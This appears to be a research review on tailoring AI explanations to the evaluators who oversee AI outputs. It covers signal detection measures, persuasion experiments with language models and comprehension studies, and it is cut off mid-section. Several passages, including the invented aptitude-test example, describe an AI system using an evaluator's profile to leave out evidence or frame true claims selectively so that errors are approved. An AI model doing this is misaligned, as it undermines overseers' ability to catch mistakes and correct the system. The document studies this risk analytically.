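# Tailoring AI explanations to an individual evaluator's beliefs and profile

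## What does it mean to tailor an explanation to an evaluator?

Tailoring an explanation means fitting its wording, order, emphasis or content to the person who will read it. Teachers and doctors do this every day. AI systems that write prose can do it too, since many have information about their reader, such as a profession, an opinion from an earlier conversation, or a habit of skipping tables. Some researchers call this personalisation. An untailored explanation is the one every reader would get if the system knew nothing about any of them.

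An evaluator (many authors say "overseer") is a reader who judges whether an AI output is correct or acceptable, either to help train a model or to decide whether the output may be used. Evaluators often rely on an explanation written by the system. Tailoring that explanation to the evaluator can make it easier to understand, but it can also make the evaluator more likely to approve the output without necessarily improving their judgment.

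### Who evaluators are and why they need explanations

Some evaluators grade or compare a model's answers before its release. Developers use these verdicts to adjust the model, so it can learn to repeat a mistake that an evaluator misses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this work with oversight after release, when the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Researchers call that arrangement consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and responds to questions from a judge who knows less. In human consultancies that the paper reviews, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

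Professionals who approve outputs before use make up much of this second group. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when they see a risk. One of their examples is a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-written report on a patient. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems.

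Evaluators often need an explanation because they cannot easily redo the work themselves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may act faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise. Research on scalable oversight addresses this difficulty by looking for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system, including when, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) puts it, the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under assessment. *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises the concern that evaluators who believe a system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

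Being able to do a task oneself only partly protects against deferring to a faulty AI system. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. As the researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of the physicians recorded their own verdict before they saw the system's, and those unaided verdicts did not get significantly worse. Only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing the system's decline unprompted. The system gave a one-word recommendation with no written reasons, so the result concerns deference to a verdict and leaves open whether reasons would have helped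 the physicians or made them defer more.

### One report, two readers

In an invented example, an employer asks an AI system whether its aptitude test puts older applicants at a disadvantage. The system examines the records of 1,000 older and 2,000 younger applicants and reports that it does not, since 29% of the older group passed, against 30% of the younger. This finding is wrong because the system had first dropped another 400 applicants whose files were incomplete. All of them had run out of time and failed, and 300 of them were older. With everyone counted, 22% of the older applicants passed, against 29% of the younger. A single line in the data notes records that the system removed incomplete files.

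A statistician and a lawyer must each sign off on the report. The system uses their professions to write a different explanation for each. The statistician's begins with the sample, then covers the treatment of incomplete files, the test and its margin of error. The lawyer's begins with the legal standard for indirect discrimination, quotes the statute, and explains why a gap of one percentage point would be a weak basis for a claim. The mistaken finding is the only false statement in either explanation. The statistician reads about the incomplete files in his second paragraph and will probably ask who those people were. The lawyer reads closely and would have caught a misquoted statute, but nothing in her explanation directs her to the data notes.

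Both readers received a matching explanation, which stresses what the reader already looks at or believes. A gap-filling explanation would stress what the reader would otherwise overlook. For the lawyer, it might begin with a plain statement that 400 applicants are missing from the figures and that three quarters of them were older. For the statistician, it would have to cover the law. If the system had made a legal mistake, such as comparing the wrong age groups, the matching explanations would have revealed it to the lawyer but not to the statistician. An error that one evaluator tends to miss and another might catch falls in an evaluator-specific blind spot.

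Matching and gap-filling explanations use the same knowledge of the evaluator. If a system knows that a lawyer never opens the data notes, it can include the notes in its explanation, or it can leave them out and write about the statute. It can therefore use what it knows about her to teach her or to win her approval. Which of these does tailoring do in practice, and which errors does it leave each evaluator likely to miss?

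### What a system knows about its reader

A profile is the information a system holds about one evaluator: demographics, expertise, opinions, past behaviour, and decision criteria, such as a rule of rejecting any report without a margin of error. Profiles can be broad. For example, a prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) instructs a model to read a user's messages and list habits, background, goals and communication style as exhaustively as possible, with a confidence score for each entry. The lowest confidence band is for entries that are "very speculative but plausible".

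The simplest way for a system to get a profile is for someone to supply it, as when the lawyer mentions her job or her firm enters it in the settings. A system with memory can also build one from past conversations. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* says that since April 2025 the chatbot's memory has drawn on both facts that users have asked it to save and insights that it gathers from their past chats. A later version synthesises memories from conversations and shows the user a summary of topics such as work, hobbies and travel. The summary is incomplete, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, so an evaluator cannot find out everything the system has stored about her.

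Systems can also infer information about a user that they were not given. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), language models can estimate a person's location, age, income and sex from a sample of writing. *ExPerT* (2026) describes a system, also called ExPerT, that estimates how much a user knows about a subject from the wording of each question and how the user types it. Such inferences can also change how a system behaves. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes personalised agents in which signals about the user affect how the agent interprets requests, retrieves context and forms plans.

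Inferred profiles can grow well beyond their evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports a small pilot with two personas in which GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 started from three facts and accumulated more than 120 inferred attributes by the eighth round of conversation. The prompt favoured accumulation by telling the models to keep earlier entries, so the contrast between models is more informative than the total. The five models that accumulated attributes fastest discarded between 0.4% and 5% of their entries from one round to the next, while two smaller models discarded 70% to 82%. This matters for the lawyer even if the system is meant only to help her, because a gap-filling explanation based on a wrong guess about her will address a gap she does not have.

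### What a system can change

The smallest adjustment is to vocabulary. An explanation for a lawyer can say "margin of error" where one for a statistician says "95% confidence interval". *ProfileXAI* (2025) presents a system that varies detail and style for machine-learning experts, domain experts and non-technical users. ExPerT also reorganises the material, so that novices get fewer abstractions and intermediate users get reasoning they can apply to new problems.

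Most systems tailor explanations by telling the model in a prompt who the reader is. In *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) consider prompting insufficient. Instead, they add vectors corresponding to the target group's attributes to the model's internal activations as it writes. They report that the resulting explanations fit the group significantly better than prompted ones. They also scored the explanations for factual accuracy and looked for a balance between accuracy and specificity, which is sensible because an explanation can become less accurate as it fits its reader better.

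Besides vocabulary, a system can change the order of the points, the emphasis on each, the selection of reasons and, at the extreme, the conclusion itself. These changes carry different risks. A change of vocabulary may blur a qualification, but the lawyer can still see the claim and question it. If the system leaves out the sentence about incomplete files, she has no sign that anything is missing and so nothing to question. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring can succeed only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Vocabulary mostly affects interpretation, order and emphasis affect what she notices, and selection determines what information is available to her.

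Tintarev and Masthoff observe in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* that an explanation of a recommended film or camera cannot mention every feature, because space and the reader's time are limited, and that the selection may need to vary because people care about different features. They cite an experiment on choosing a house, in which tailored arguments, such as praise of the location for someone who cares a lot about location, made people more likely to choose a house than untailored arguments did. The experimenters could hardly find out whether those people would have liked living there, so the result measures persuasion, not the quality of the decision. The tailored arguments may have given people the information they needed, or may have distracted them from a house's faults.

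Requiring every statement to be true is not enough either. Holland and colleagues examine a formal model of debate between AI agents in which the rules constrain the accuracy of each claim. They argue that an agent may still be able to choose which correct claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. When many arguments would win, the agent can pick one that also serves another objective. Their mathematics measures how much information about a hidden variable these choices leak while the verdict stays correct. It does not model a human reader's mistakes, but tailoring uses the same freedom to choose what to present and how.

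Changing an explanation's conclusion is different from changing how the explanation reaches it. If a system tells a lawyer that a test is fair but tells a statistician that the evidence is inconclusive, the two are judging different outputs, and neither can rely on the other's approval.

An evaluator may find it hard to tell that a system has tailored an explanation to them. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) reports a study of explanations for construction planning in which participants tried to say whether the system had written a given explanation for an AI expert, a domain expert or a non-expert. They were right 49.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and their success varied widely. These participants knew that the system had written each explanation for some profile. The lawyer may not know this, and has no other version of the explanation to compare.

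### Understanding, accepting and judging correctly

Comprehension, acceptance and correct judgement are different outcomes that are easy to confuse. Comprehension is how well a reader can answer questions about the explanation or the output, measured by a test rather than by the reader's own impression. Acceptance is the share of outputs that an evaluator approves, whether or not they are right. Correct judgement means approving right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, and a wrong output that the evaluator approves is a missed error. The lawyer could answer every test question about her explanation correctly and still approve a false finding. Tintarev and Masthoff similarly note that the aims of explaining recommendations, such as satisfaction and good decisions, can conflict.

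Correct judgement has two components, which psychologists have long separated using signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. In the theory, each output strikes the evaluator as more or less convincing. Right outputs are more convincing on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap, and the evaluator approves any output convincing enough to pass some threshold. Sensitivity is how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones, and it is higher when the groups overlap less. The criterion is where she sets the threshold, which reflects how ready she is to approve outputs in general.

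Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. Let H be the share of right outputs that the evaluator approves and F the share of wrong outputs that she approves. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") measures sensitivity, and a value of 0 means the evaluator cannot tell right from wrong. A negative value of the criterion, c, means the evaluator leans towards approval.

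In a hypothetical example, an evaluator sees 100 right and 100 wrong outputs. With untailored explanations, she approves 80 of the right outputs and 40 of the wrong ones. With tailored explanations, she approves 90 of the right outputs and 60 of the wrong ones.

| | Untailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs approved | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs approved (missed errors) | 40% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.10 | 1.03 |
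| Criterion, c | −0.29 | −0.77 |
| Accuracy if half of all outputs are wrong | 70% | 65% |
| Accuracy if 5% of all outputs are wrong | 79% | 87.5% |

Sensitivity barely changes, and with only 100 outputs of each kind, a difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. The criterion shifts clearly towards approval, and the number of missed errors rises by half.

The last row shows the evaluator's overall accuracy rising by 8.5 percentage points, even though she misses more errors. Among 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong, she now misses 30 errors, up from 20, but rejects only 95 good outputs, down from 190. A company that tracked accuracy alone would conclude that tailoring had made her a better evaluator, but she would score even higher, 95%, if she approved everything unread. More generally, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that being ready to accept advice improves performance when the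 AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt it when the person is more accurate. More approval can therefore be a reasonable policy if a missed error does little more harm than a needless rejection. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure when the evaluator's main purpose is to catch rare, serious errors.

The distinction also affects which remedies will work. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because they become less ready to flag a fault. Remedies for this would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. Similarly, a stricter standard could undo the effect of tailoring if it has only made the lawyer readier to approve reports. But if tailoring has removed the evidence that separates a bad report from a good one, a stricter standard will make her reject more reports of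 both kinds.

AI assistance can shift people's criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some unaided and others with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. All three designs in which the AI made a recommendation lowered people's criterion, by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with working unaided, and the shift was largest when an explanation accompanied the recommendation. A design that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation produced no significant shift. Neither sensitivity nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups, though with 20 trials per person the experiment could have missed a modest change in sensitivity. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. In this task, "yes" meant that the theme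 was present, not that the AI was right, and the explanations did not vary with the reader.

Both measures also average over every kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 that was three points too harsh or three points too lenient. Some teachers believed that a colleague had set the mark, others that an AI had. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from an AI gave marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who believed it came from a colleague. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Deference was strongest among younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers. So even without tailoring, which errors are missed depends on both the error and the evaluator. The statistician and the lawyer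 could have identical values of d′ and c but miss the errors in entirely different reports. Detecting this would require a record of which errors each of them missed.

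## Do language models persuade better when they know who they are talking to?

The system focused its explanation to the lawyer on the statute because it had information about her profession. Whether this makes her approve a false finding depends partly on whether models persuade better when they have information about their reader. Researchers have studied this mostly with political opinions, under the names personalised persuasion and microtargeting. In a typical experiment, a model argues for a position to two groups of readers, with information about only one group, and the researchers compare how much each group's opinions change.

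Language models are probably more persuasive when they know who they are talking to, but only slightly on average. The largest experiment found a gain of less than half a percentage point, and several smaller ones found none. One debate experiment has a much larger headline figure, but it compares a personalised model with human debaters, so it does not isolate the effect of personalisation. The paper's claim that the personal information itself had made a significant difference was corrected in September 2026.

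### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate social and political questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. They then debated either another participant or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions their opponent could see these answers. The researchers also divided the questions into three groups, on which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions, which made 12 conditions with 50 debates each. When GPT-4 had the answers, the researchers prompted it to use them "astutely" to find arguments more likely to convince that participant.

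The debates lasted about ten minutes, and participants argued a randomly assigned side. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers reversed the scale for participants who had argued in favour, turning a rating of A into 6 − A, so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the opponent's. A regression model then estimated how much each condition raised the odds of a higher final rating, given the participant's initial rating.

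People who debated GPT-4 when it had a profile of them had 81.2% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's view than people in ordinary debates between humans (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so even odds of 1 would rise to 1.812, which is a chance of 1.812 ÷ 2.812, or 64.4%. Salvi and colleagues also report that personalised GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This figure restates the same estimate and is not a count of debates GPT-4 won. Each participant had only one debate, so nobody faced both kinds of opponent.

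This comparison changes two things at once, because the opponent is a model instead of a person and also has a profile. GPT-4 without a profile raised the odds by 21.9% over human debaters, but the interval ran from −16.2% to 77.3%, so it may have been no better. Human debaters with a profile did 15.7% worse than those without, which could also be chance. They had only a few minutes to read the profile and decide how to use it.

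Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) called this difference significant (P = 0.04) in a preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. The preprint had 820 participants, and its results (81.7% with the profile and 21.3% without) were nearly identical to those in the journal article, which repeated the claim of significance. That claim rested on a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) put the gain at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6% and P = 0.07. They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish an advantage for personalisation, and they point to the small number of people in each condition.

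Even with the correction, the profile may have helped, since the interval runs from a slight decrease in the odds to more than a doubling. Multiplying the estimate for replacing a person with GPT-4 (1.219) by the estimate for adding the profile (1.487) gives the headline figure of 1.81. Taken at face value, the profile contributed more than the switch from human to model, but neither estimate is clearly different from 1.

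Opinions moved very little. In the preprint, people who debated another person ended 0.22 points further from their opponent on the five-point scale, while people who debated personalised GPT-4 ended 0.14 points closer. Salvi and colleagues suggest that arguing a side made participants more convinced of it. Part of what GPT-4 did was cancel this effect.

GPT-4's style also changed little when it had the profile, as measured by tone, pronouns, analytical language and readability. If the profile helped, it probably did so by changing which arguments GPT-4 chose.

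### Tailored messages against strong untailored ones

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made the direct comparison with nearly ten times as many people. Their 8,587 US participants each answered questions about one of four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Before answering, most read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of their attributes, such as age, occupation, religion and party. Others read a persuasive GPT-4 message written for a general audience, a smaller group read one tailored to attributes they did not have, and a control group read nothing.

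Averaged over the four issues, the untailored message raised support by 6.20 percentage points and the correctly tailored message by 4.83. That difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23), but there is no sign that tailoring helped. On China and NATO, the correctly tailored messages did significantly worse than the untailored ones, by 4.65 and 2.75 points. Messages tailored to the wrong attributes raised support by 3.12 points on average, about half as much as the untailored message. Each additional attribute given to GPT-4 added an estimated 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

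Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons. The best case for a policy may not depend on who is reading it. GPT-4 may also be wrong about what a narrow demographic group believes. Even if it is right about the group's typical view, it may write to a stereotype and put off the many members who do not share that view. Similarly, a system that has only the lawyer's profession to go on can write for a typical lawyer, but lawyers differ in what they check.

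Experiments with psychological profiles have found more support for tailoring. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies, with 1,788 people in total, in which ChatGPT messages matched to readers' psychological profiles had significantly more influence than unpersonalised ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political adverts that ChatGPT had reworded to suit readers' personalities. Salvi and colleagues summarise the result as a slight advantage over generic adverts.

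Knowing about the tailoring may not protect people from it. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, added warning pop-ups to personality-tailored political adverts in three studies, and the adverts kept their persuasive advantage. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found in two studies of controversial political issues that neither customised messages nor messages that drew the reader into an exchange were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

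The two groups of researchers disagree less than their results suggest. Teeny and Matz cautioned against treating the microtargeting experiment as proof that generative AI cannot improve personalised persuasion. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed. They had tested one model with one style of prompt, and they expected other experiments might find an advantage.

### The largest experiment

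The most precise estimate comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues, 707 in total, with one of 19 models. The model argued for an assigned position, and conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

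The researchers tried three ways of personalising. The simplest was to put the participant's initial rating, and their written reason for it, into the model's prompt. The second was to fine-tune models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the reason and further details such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The third was to train a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, it picked the reply with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 options, and in a random half of cases it could take the participant's profile into account.

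Pooled over all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. In the *Science* version, Hackenburg and colleagues give the same estimate and add that the unpersonalised conversations moved people by 8.5 points, so personalisation made the models about 5% more persuasive. Other changes in the same experiments had larger effects, shown below in percentage points.

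| Change | Effect without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information, all methods | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt to persuade | 8.34 | 2.29 |
| Reward model chooses the replies, open-source models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model chooses the replies, developers' own finished models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025, instead of August 2024 | 8.62 | 3.50 |
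| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, instead of a written message by it | 6.1 | 2.94 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training, the training a model gets after learning from its initial mass of text, matters more than personalisation, but this depends on the kind of post-training. Using the reward model with models that developers had already finished, such as GPT-4.5, produced a gain of 0.63 points, close to the gain from personalisation. The two versions of GPT-4o differed far more, but only OpenAI knows what it changed.

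The prompt that asked for facts worked better than seven others, including prompts for storytelling and for appeals to the reader's moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Claims were also less accurate under the prompt that asked for facts. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

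The persuasion does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became neither more persuasive nor significantly less so. This is a weak test of whether people notice falsehoods, because the difference in accuracy was so small.

The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, post-training and personalisation. These moved people by 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5. Almost 30% of the claims in them were inaccurate. Withholding personal information from a model would therefore leave most of its persuasive power intact. For an evaluator, a long explanation full of plausible facts may be more dangerous than one tailored to her.

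### Donations and wrong profiles

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured persuasion through donations, which require people to give up money, rather than through opinions in a survey. Participants saw six social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one addressed the participant's own combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one addressed the opposite combination. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal meant for young, secular, left-leaning women.

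Caffier and colleagues ran this experiment twice. Among the first 658 participants, the personalised posts raised no more than the generic ones, but the wrongly personalised posts raised less. Among the next 642, the personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, the generic posts 11.1% and the wrongly personalised posts 11.0%. The correctly personalised posts therefore raised more than the wrongly personalised ones in both runs, but more than the generic ones only in the second.

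The percentages behind that gain combine posts by GPT-4.5 with posts by people, so they don't isolate the effect for language models. The researchers used the same GPT-4.5 posts in both experiments but commissioned new human posts for the second, whose writers addressed people like themselves and competed for a bonus. The gain did not differ significantly between human and machine posts, so it may hold for both. But participants in the second experiment also rated how persuasive each post was, and they rated GPT-4.5's posts about the same whether they were personalised to the right profile (4.93 out of 7) or generic (4.94). Its wrongly personalised posts scored 4.55.

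A mistaken profile lowered the ratings more than a correct one raised them, much as wrong attributes weakened GPT-4's political messages. This matters for systems that guess a person's profile, because they can infer more than the evidence supports. If a system gets the lawyer's profile wrong, she might be less likely to approve its report, whether or not the report is correct.

### Heart rate and pupil size

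In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a model information that people do not knowingly provide. The 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of these conversations, the model received measures of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn. After their second conversation, participants learned for the first time that the model could read these signals.

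Before disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. After disclosure, this gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33 and was no longer significant. Disclosure always came halfway through, however, so practice or tiredness could also explain the change. Across all four conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved towards the chatbot's in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without them.

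These effects are large for such a small experiment, but they may not come from the signals. When Wei and colleagues withheld the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a tone and adapt. In a pilot, judges saw emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the signals and an instruction to use them, but in only 38 of 252 when it had the instruction alone. The signals evidently helped to change what the model wrote, but the pilot could not show whether they made it more persuasive. The main experiment had no condition in which the chatbot received the instructions with either no signals or another participant's signals.

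In the conversation logs, an average of 92% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it lacked the signals, compared with 68% when it had them. A simpler explanation may be that a chatbot seems more persuasive when it asks fewer questions and makes more assertions, whether or not it has information about the person's heart.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement may be noise. Suppose people's final ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, after adjusting for their initial ratings. With 150 people in each of two groups, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points, roughly five times the 0.43-point gain from personalisation in the British experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group. Smaller experiments will usually miss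 it, and the few that find a significant effect will tend to exaggerate its size.

The type of information matters too, but the evidence on which type helps most is mixed. Age and party are poor predictors of how someone will respond to a particular argument. Personality may be more useful, which would fit the positive results with psychological profiles. But in the British experiments, the gain was small even though the models received participants' own reasons for their opinions.

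This may be because a model without a profile can ask people what they think and adapt to the answer. The unpersonalised models had several turns to do this, so a written statement of the participant's reasons may have added little to what they could soon learn by asking. In the debates with GPT-4, by contrast, the researchers assigned participants a side to argue, so what participants said was a poor guide to what they believed, and a profile may have been more useful. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it cannot account for the microtargeting experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote a single message and personal information still did not help.

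The strength of the untailored message is a better explanation there. In both conditions, Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should choose its arguments, tone and style strategically. Tailoring had to improve on an already effective message, and it may have led GPT-4 to replace the strongest general argument with one that merely suited the reader's demographic group. The debate experiment left more room for improvement, because GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, too few to pile up facts. In the headset experiment, the comparison chatbot was not even told to adapt its tone.

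An average can also hide large effects on a few people. A mean gain of 0.43 points could mean that tailoring moved everyone by 0.43 points, or that it moved one person in ten by 4.3 points and the rest not at all. It could also be the net result of persuading some people and irritating others. An experiment that measures each person's response to only one version cannot tell these possibilities apart. Comparing subgroups helps a little. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over significantly more than younger people, but found no such difference by gender, education or party. For a company with three evaluators, an average over thousands of strangers is a poor guide to how each evaluator will respond.

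Some benchmarks use a language model to play a reader with a given profile and report whether an argument has changed the reader's mind. This makes comparing many models and prompts cheaper than it would be with recruited people. The results can show whether a model uses a profile at all, but not how much real people would change their views. Hackenburg and Margetts cite an evaluation in which none of nine language models accurately reproduced the opinions of 22 demographic groups in the United States. If the persuading model and the simulated reader share a stereotype about older women, a message based on it will work in the simulation but may fail with an actual older woman.

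### Persuasion is not correct judgement

An evaluator's task has a right answer, but most of the tasks in these experiments did not. In the debates with GPT-4, each participant faced a randomly chosen side. In the British experiments, the model argued for positions that the researchers assigned from a politically balanced list. A participant who was persuaded by the model had not thereby made or corrected a mistake.

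A persuasion experiment therefore cannot measure sensitivity or the criterion, because nobody has sorted the positions into right and wrong. At most, it measures acceptance. It would show movement towards the model's position whether tailoring made the lawyer readier to approve any report or helped her recognise the sound ones.

In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how many of the models' claims were accurate, but not whether participants could tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

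Evaluators would probably be harder to sway than these participants, because their job is to look for faults, they can often check a claim, and they usually know the subject. In the preprint of the debate experiment, participants were much less likely to change their opinions on topics that people in a separate survey had said they knew more about. Evaluators also know that a machine wrote the explanation, though this may not protect them. About three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI, and participants who believed they were facing an AI moved further towards their opponent's side. Salvi and colleagues caution that the change of mind may have led to the belief, since people may have taken a well-written argument as a sign of AI.

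Other differences point the opposite way. The participants encountered a model once, and it usually had information about their demographics, personality or opinion on one issue. An evaluator may work with the same system for months, and a system with memory could learn which of its reports she rejected and why. An explanation matched to her decision criteria would draw on what she checks before she approves something. None of these experiments gave a model that kind of information.

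## Do people understand an explanation better when it is tailored to them?

The persuasion experiments measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they understood the argument. A profile might still help a model write an explanation the lawyer can follow, even if it adds little to the model's persuasiveness.

Tailoring can probably improve comprehension, but this depends on what the system knows about the reader. In the most striking recent experiment, the share of questions people answered correctly was about 20 percentage points higher when the order of the sentences reflected how they had written about similar information. This is a single study and needs repeating. In studies that fitted explanations to people's stated preferences, people often liked the explanations better, but their decisions were no better and sometimes worse.

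### Why one explanation may not suit every reader

*ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of explaining why the sky is blue. A high-school student may be satisfied to learn that sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules. A physics graduate already knows this, and may want to hear that the scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of the wavelength. The student learns nothing new if the explanation is too simple, and can't connect it to anything familiar if it mentions the solar zenith angle without defining the term.

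Educational psychologists have found that help that benefits a novice can hinder an expert, which they call the expertise reversal effect. Beginners typically learn more from studying a worked solution than from solving the problem themselves, but the advantage shrinks as they gain experience and can eventually reverse. The usual explanation is that working memory is limited, and an expert uses some of it to reconcile each redundant step with what she already knows. A paragraph defining the margin of error could help the lawyer, but it might distract the statistician from the sentence about incomplete files.

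The evidence is much weaker for matching lessons to "learning styles", such as a preference for pictures or for words. Pashler and colleagues reviewed this research in 2008 and found almost no good evidence that matching helps. They pointed out that tailoring is justified only if different methods work best for different groups, so it isn't enough to show that the groups have different preferences or scores. Suppose that people who prefer diagrams score 80% with diagrams and 70% with text, while people who prefer text score 75% with diagrams and 65% with text. Diagrams work better for both groups, so giving each group what it prefers would lower the second group's scores.

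Tailoring an explanation to prior knowledge can pass this test, because novices and experts sometimes need different explanations. The same test applies to AI explanations.

### The same sentences in a different order

The cleanest experiment on tailored explanations changed only the order of the sentences. In *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku, 2026), 122 people first read descriptions of four services, such as a mobile-phone plan and home cleaning. Each description covered price, access, what the service includes, what the experience involves, availability and terms of use. Participants then wrote freely about how they interpreted each description. Software compared their sentences with the six pieces of information and estimated how prominent each piece was in their writing. Each reader's profile was the average of these estimates over the four texts.

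Within about a month, the same people read recommendations for a film screening, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each recommendation came with an explanation of six short sentences, one for each kind of information. The system ordered the sentences by how prominent each kind was in the reader's profile, starting with the most prominent. It then put together the two kinds that the reader had most often mentioned in the same sentence. This step changed the order for only 28 of the 122 readers, so the profile was essentially a ranking of what each person tended to write about.

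Each participant read one explanation in each of four conditions. The order of its six sentences came from the participant's own profile, another participant's profile, an average of the other 121 participants, or the language model Mistral-7B. The model received the reader's profile, the recommendation and the six sentences, and could reorder the sentences but not rewrite them.

Participants read the explanation at their own pace, and then it disappeared. They said whether they would accept the recommendation and answered two multiple-choice questions, one about a single fact and one that required combining at least two pieces of information.

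| Source of the order | Correct answers | Would accept the recommendation | Agreed that they had understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own profile | 86.5% | 39.3% | 63.1% |
| Another reader's profile | 66.0% | 41.0% | 32.8% |
| Average of the other readers | 63.9% | 45.9% | 34.4% |
| Language model with the reader's own profile | 73.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |

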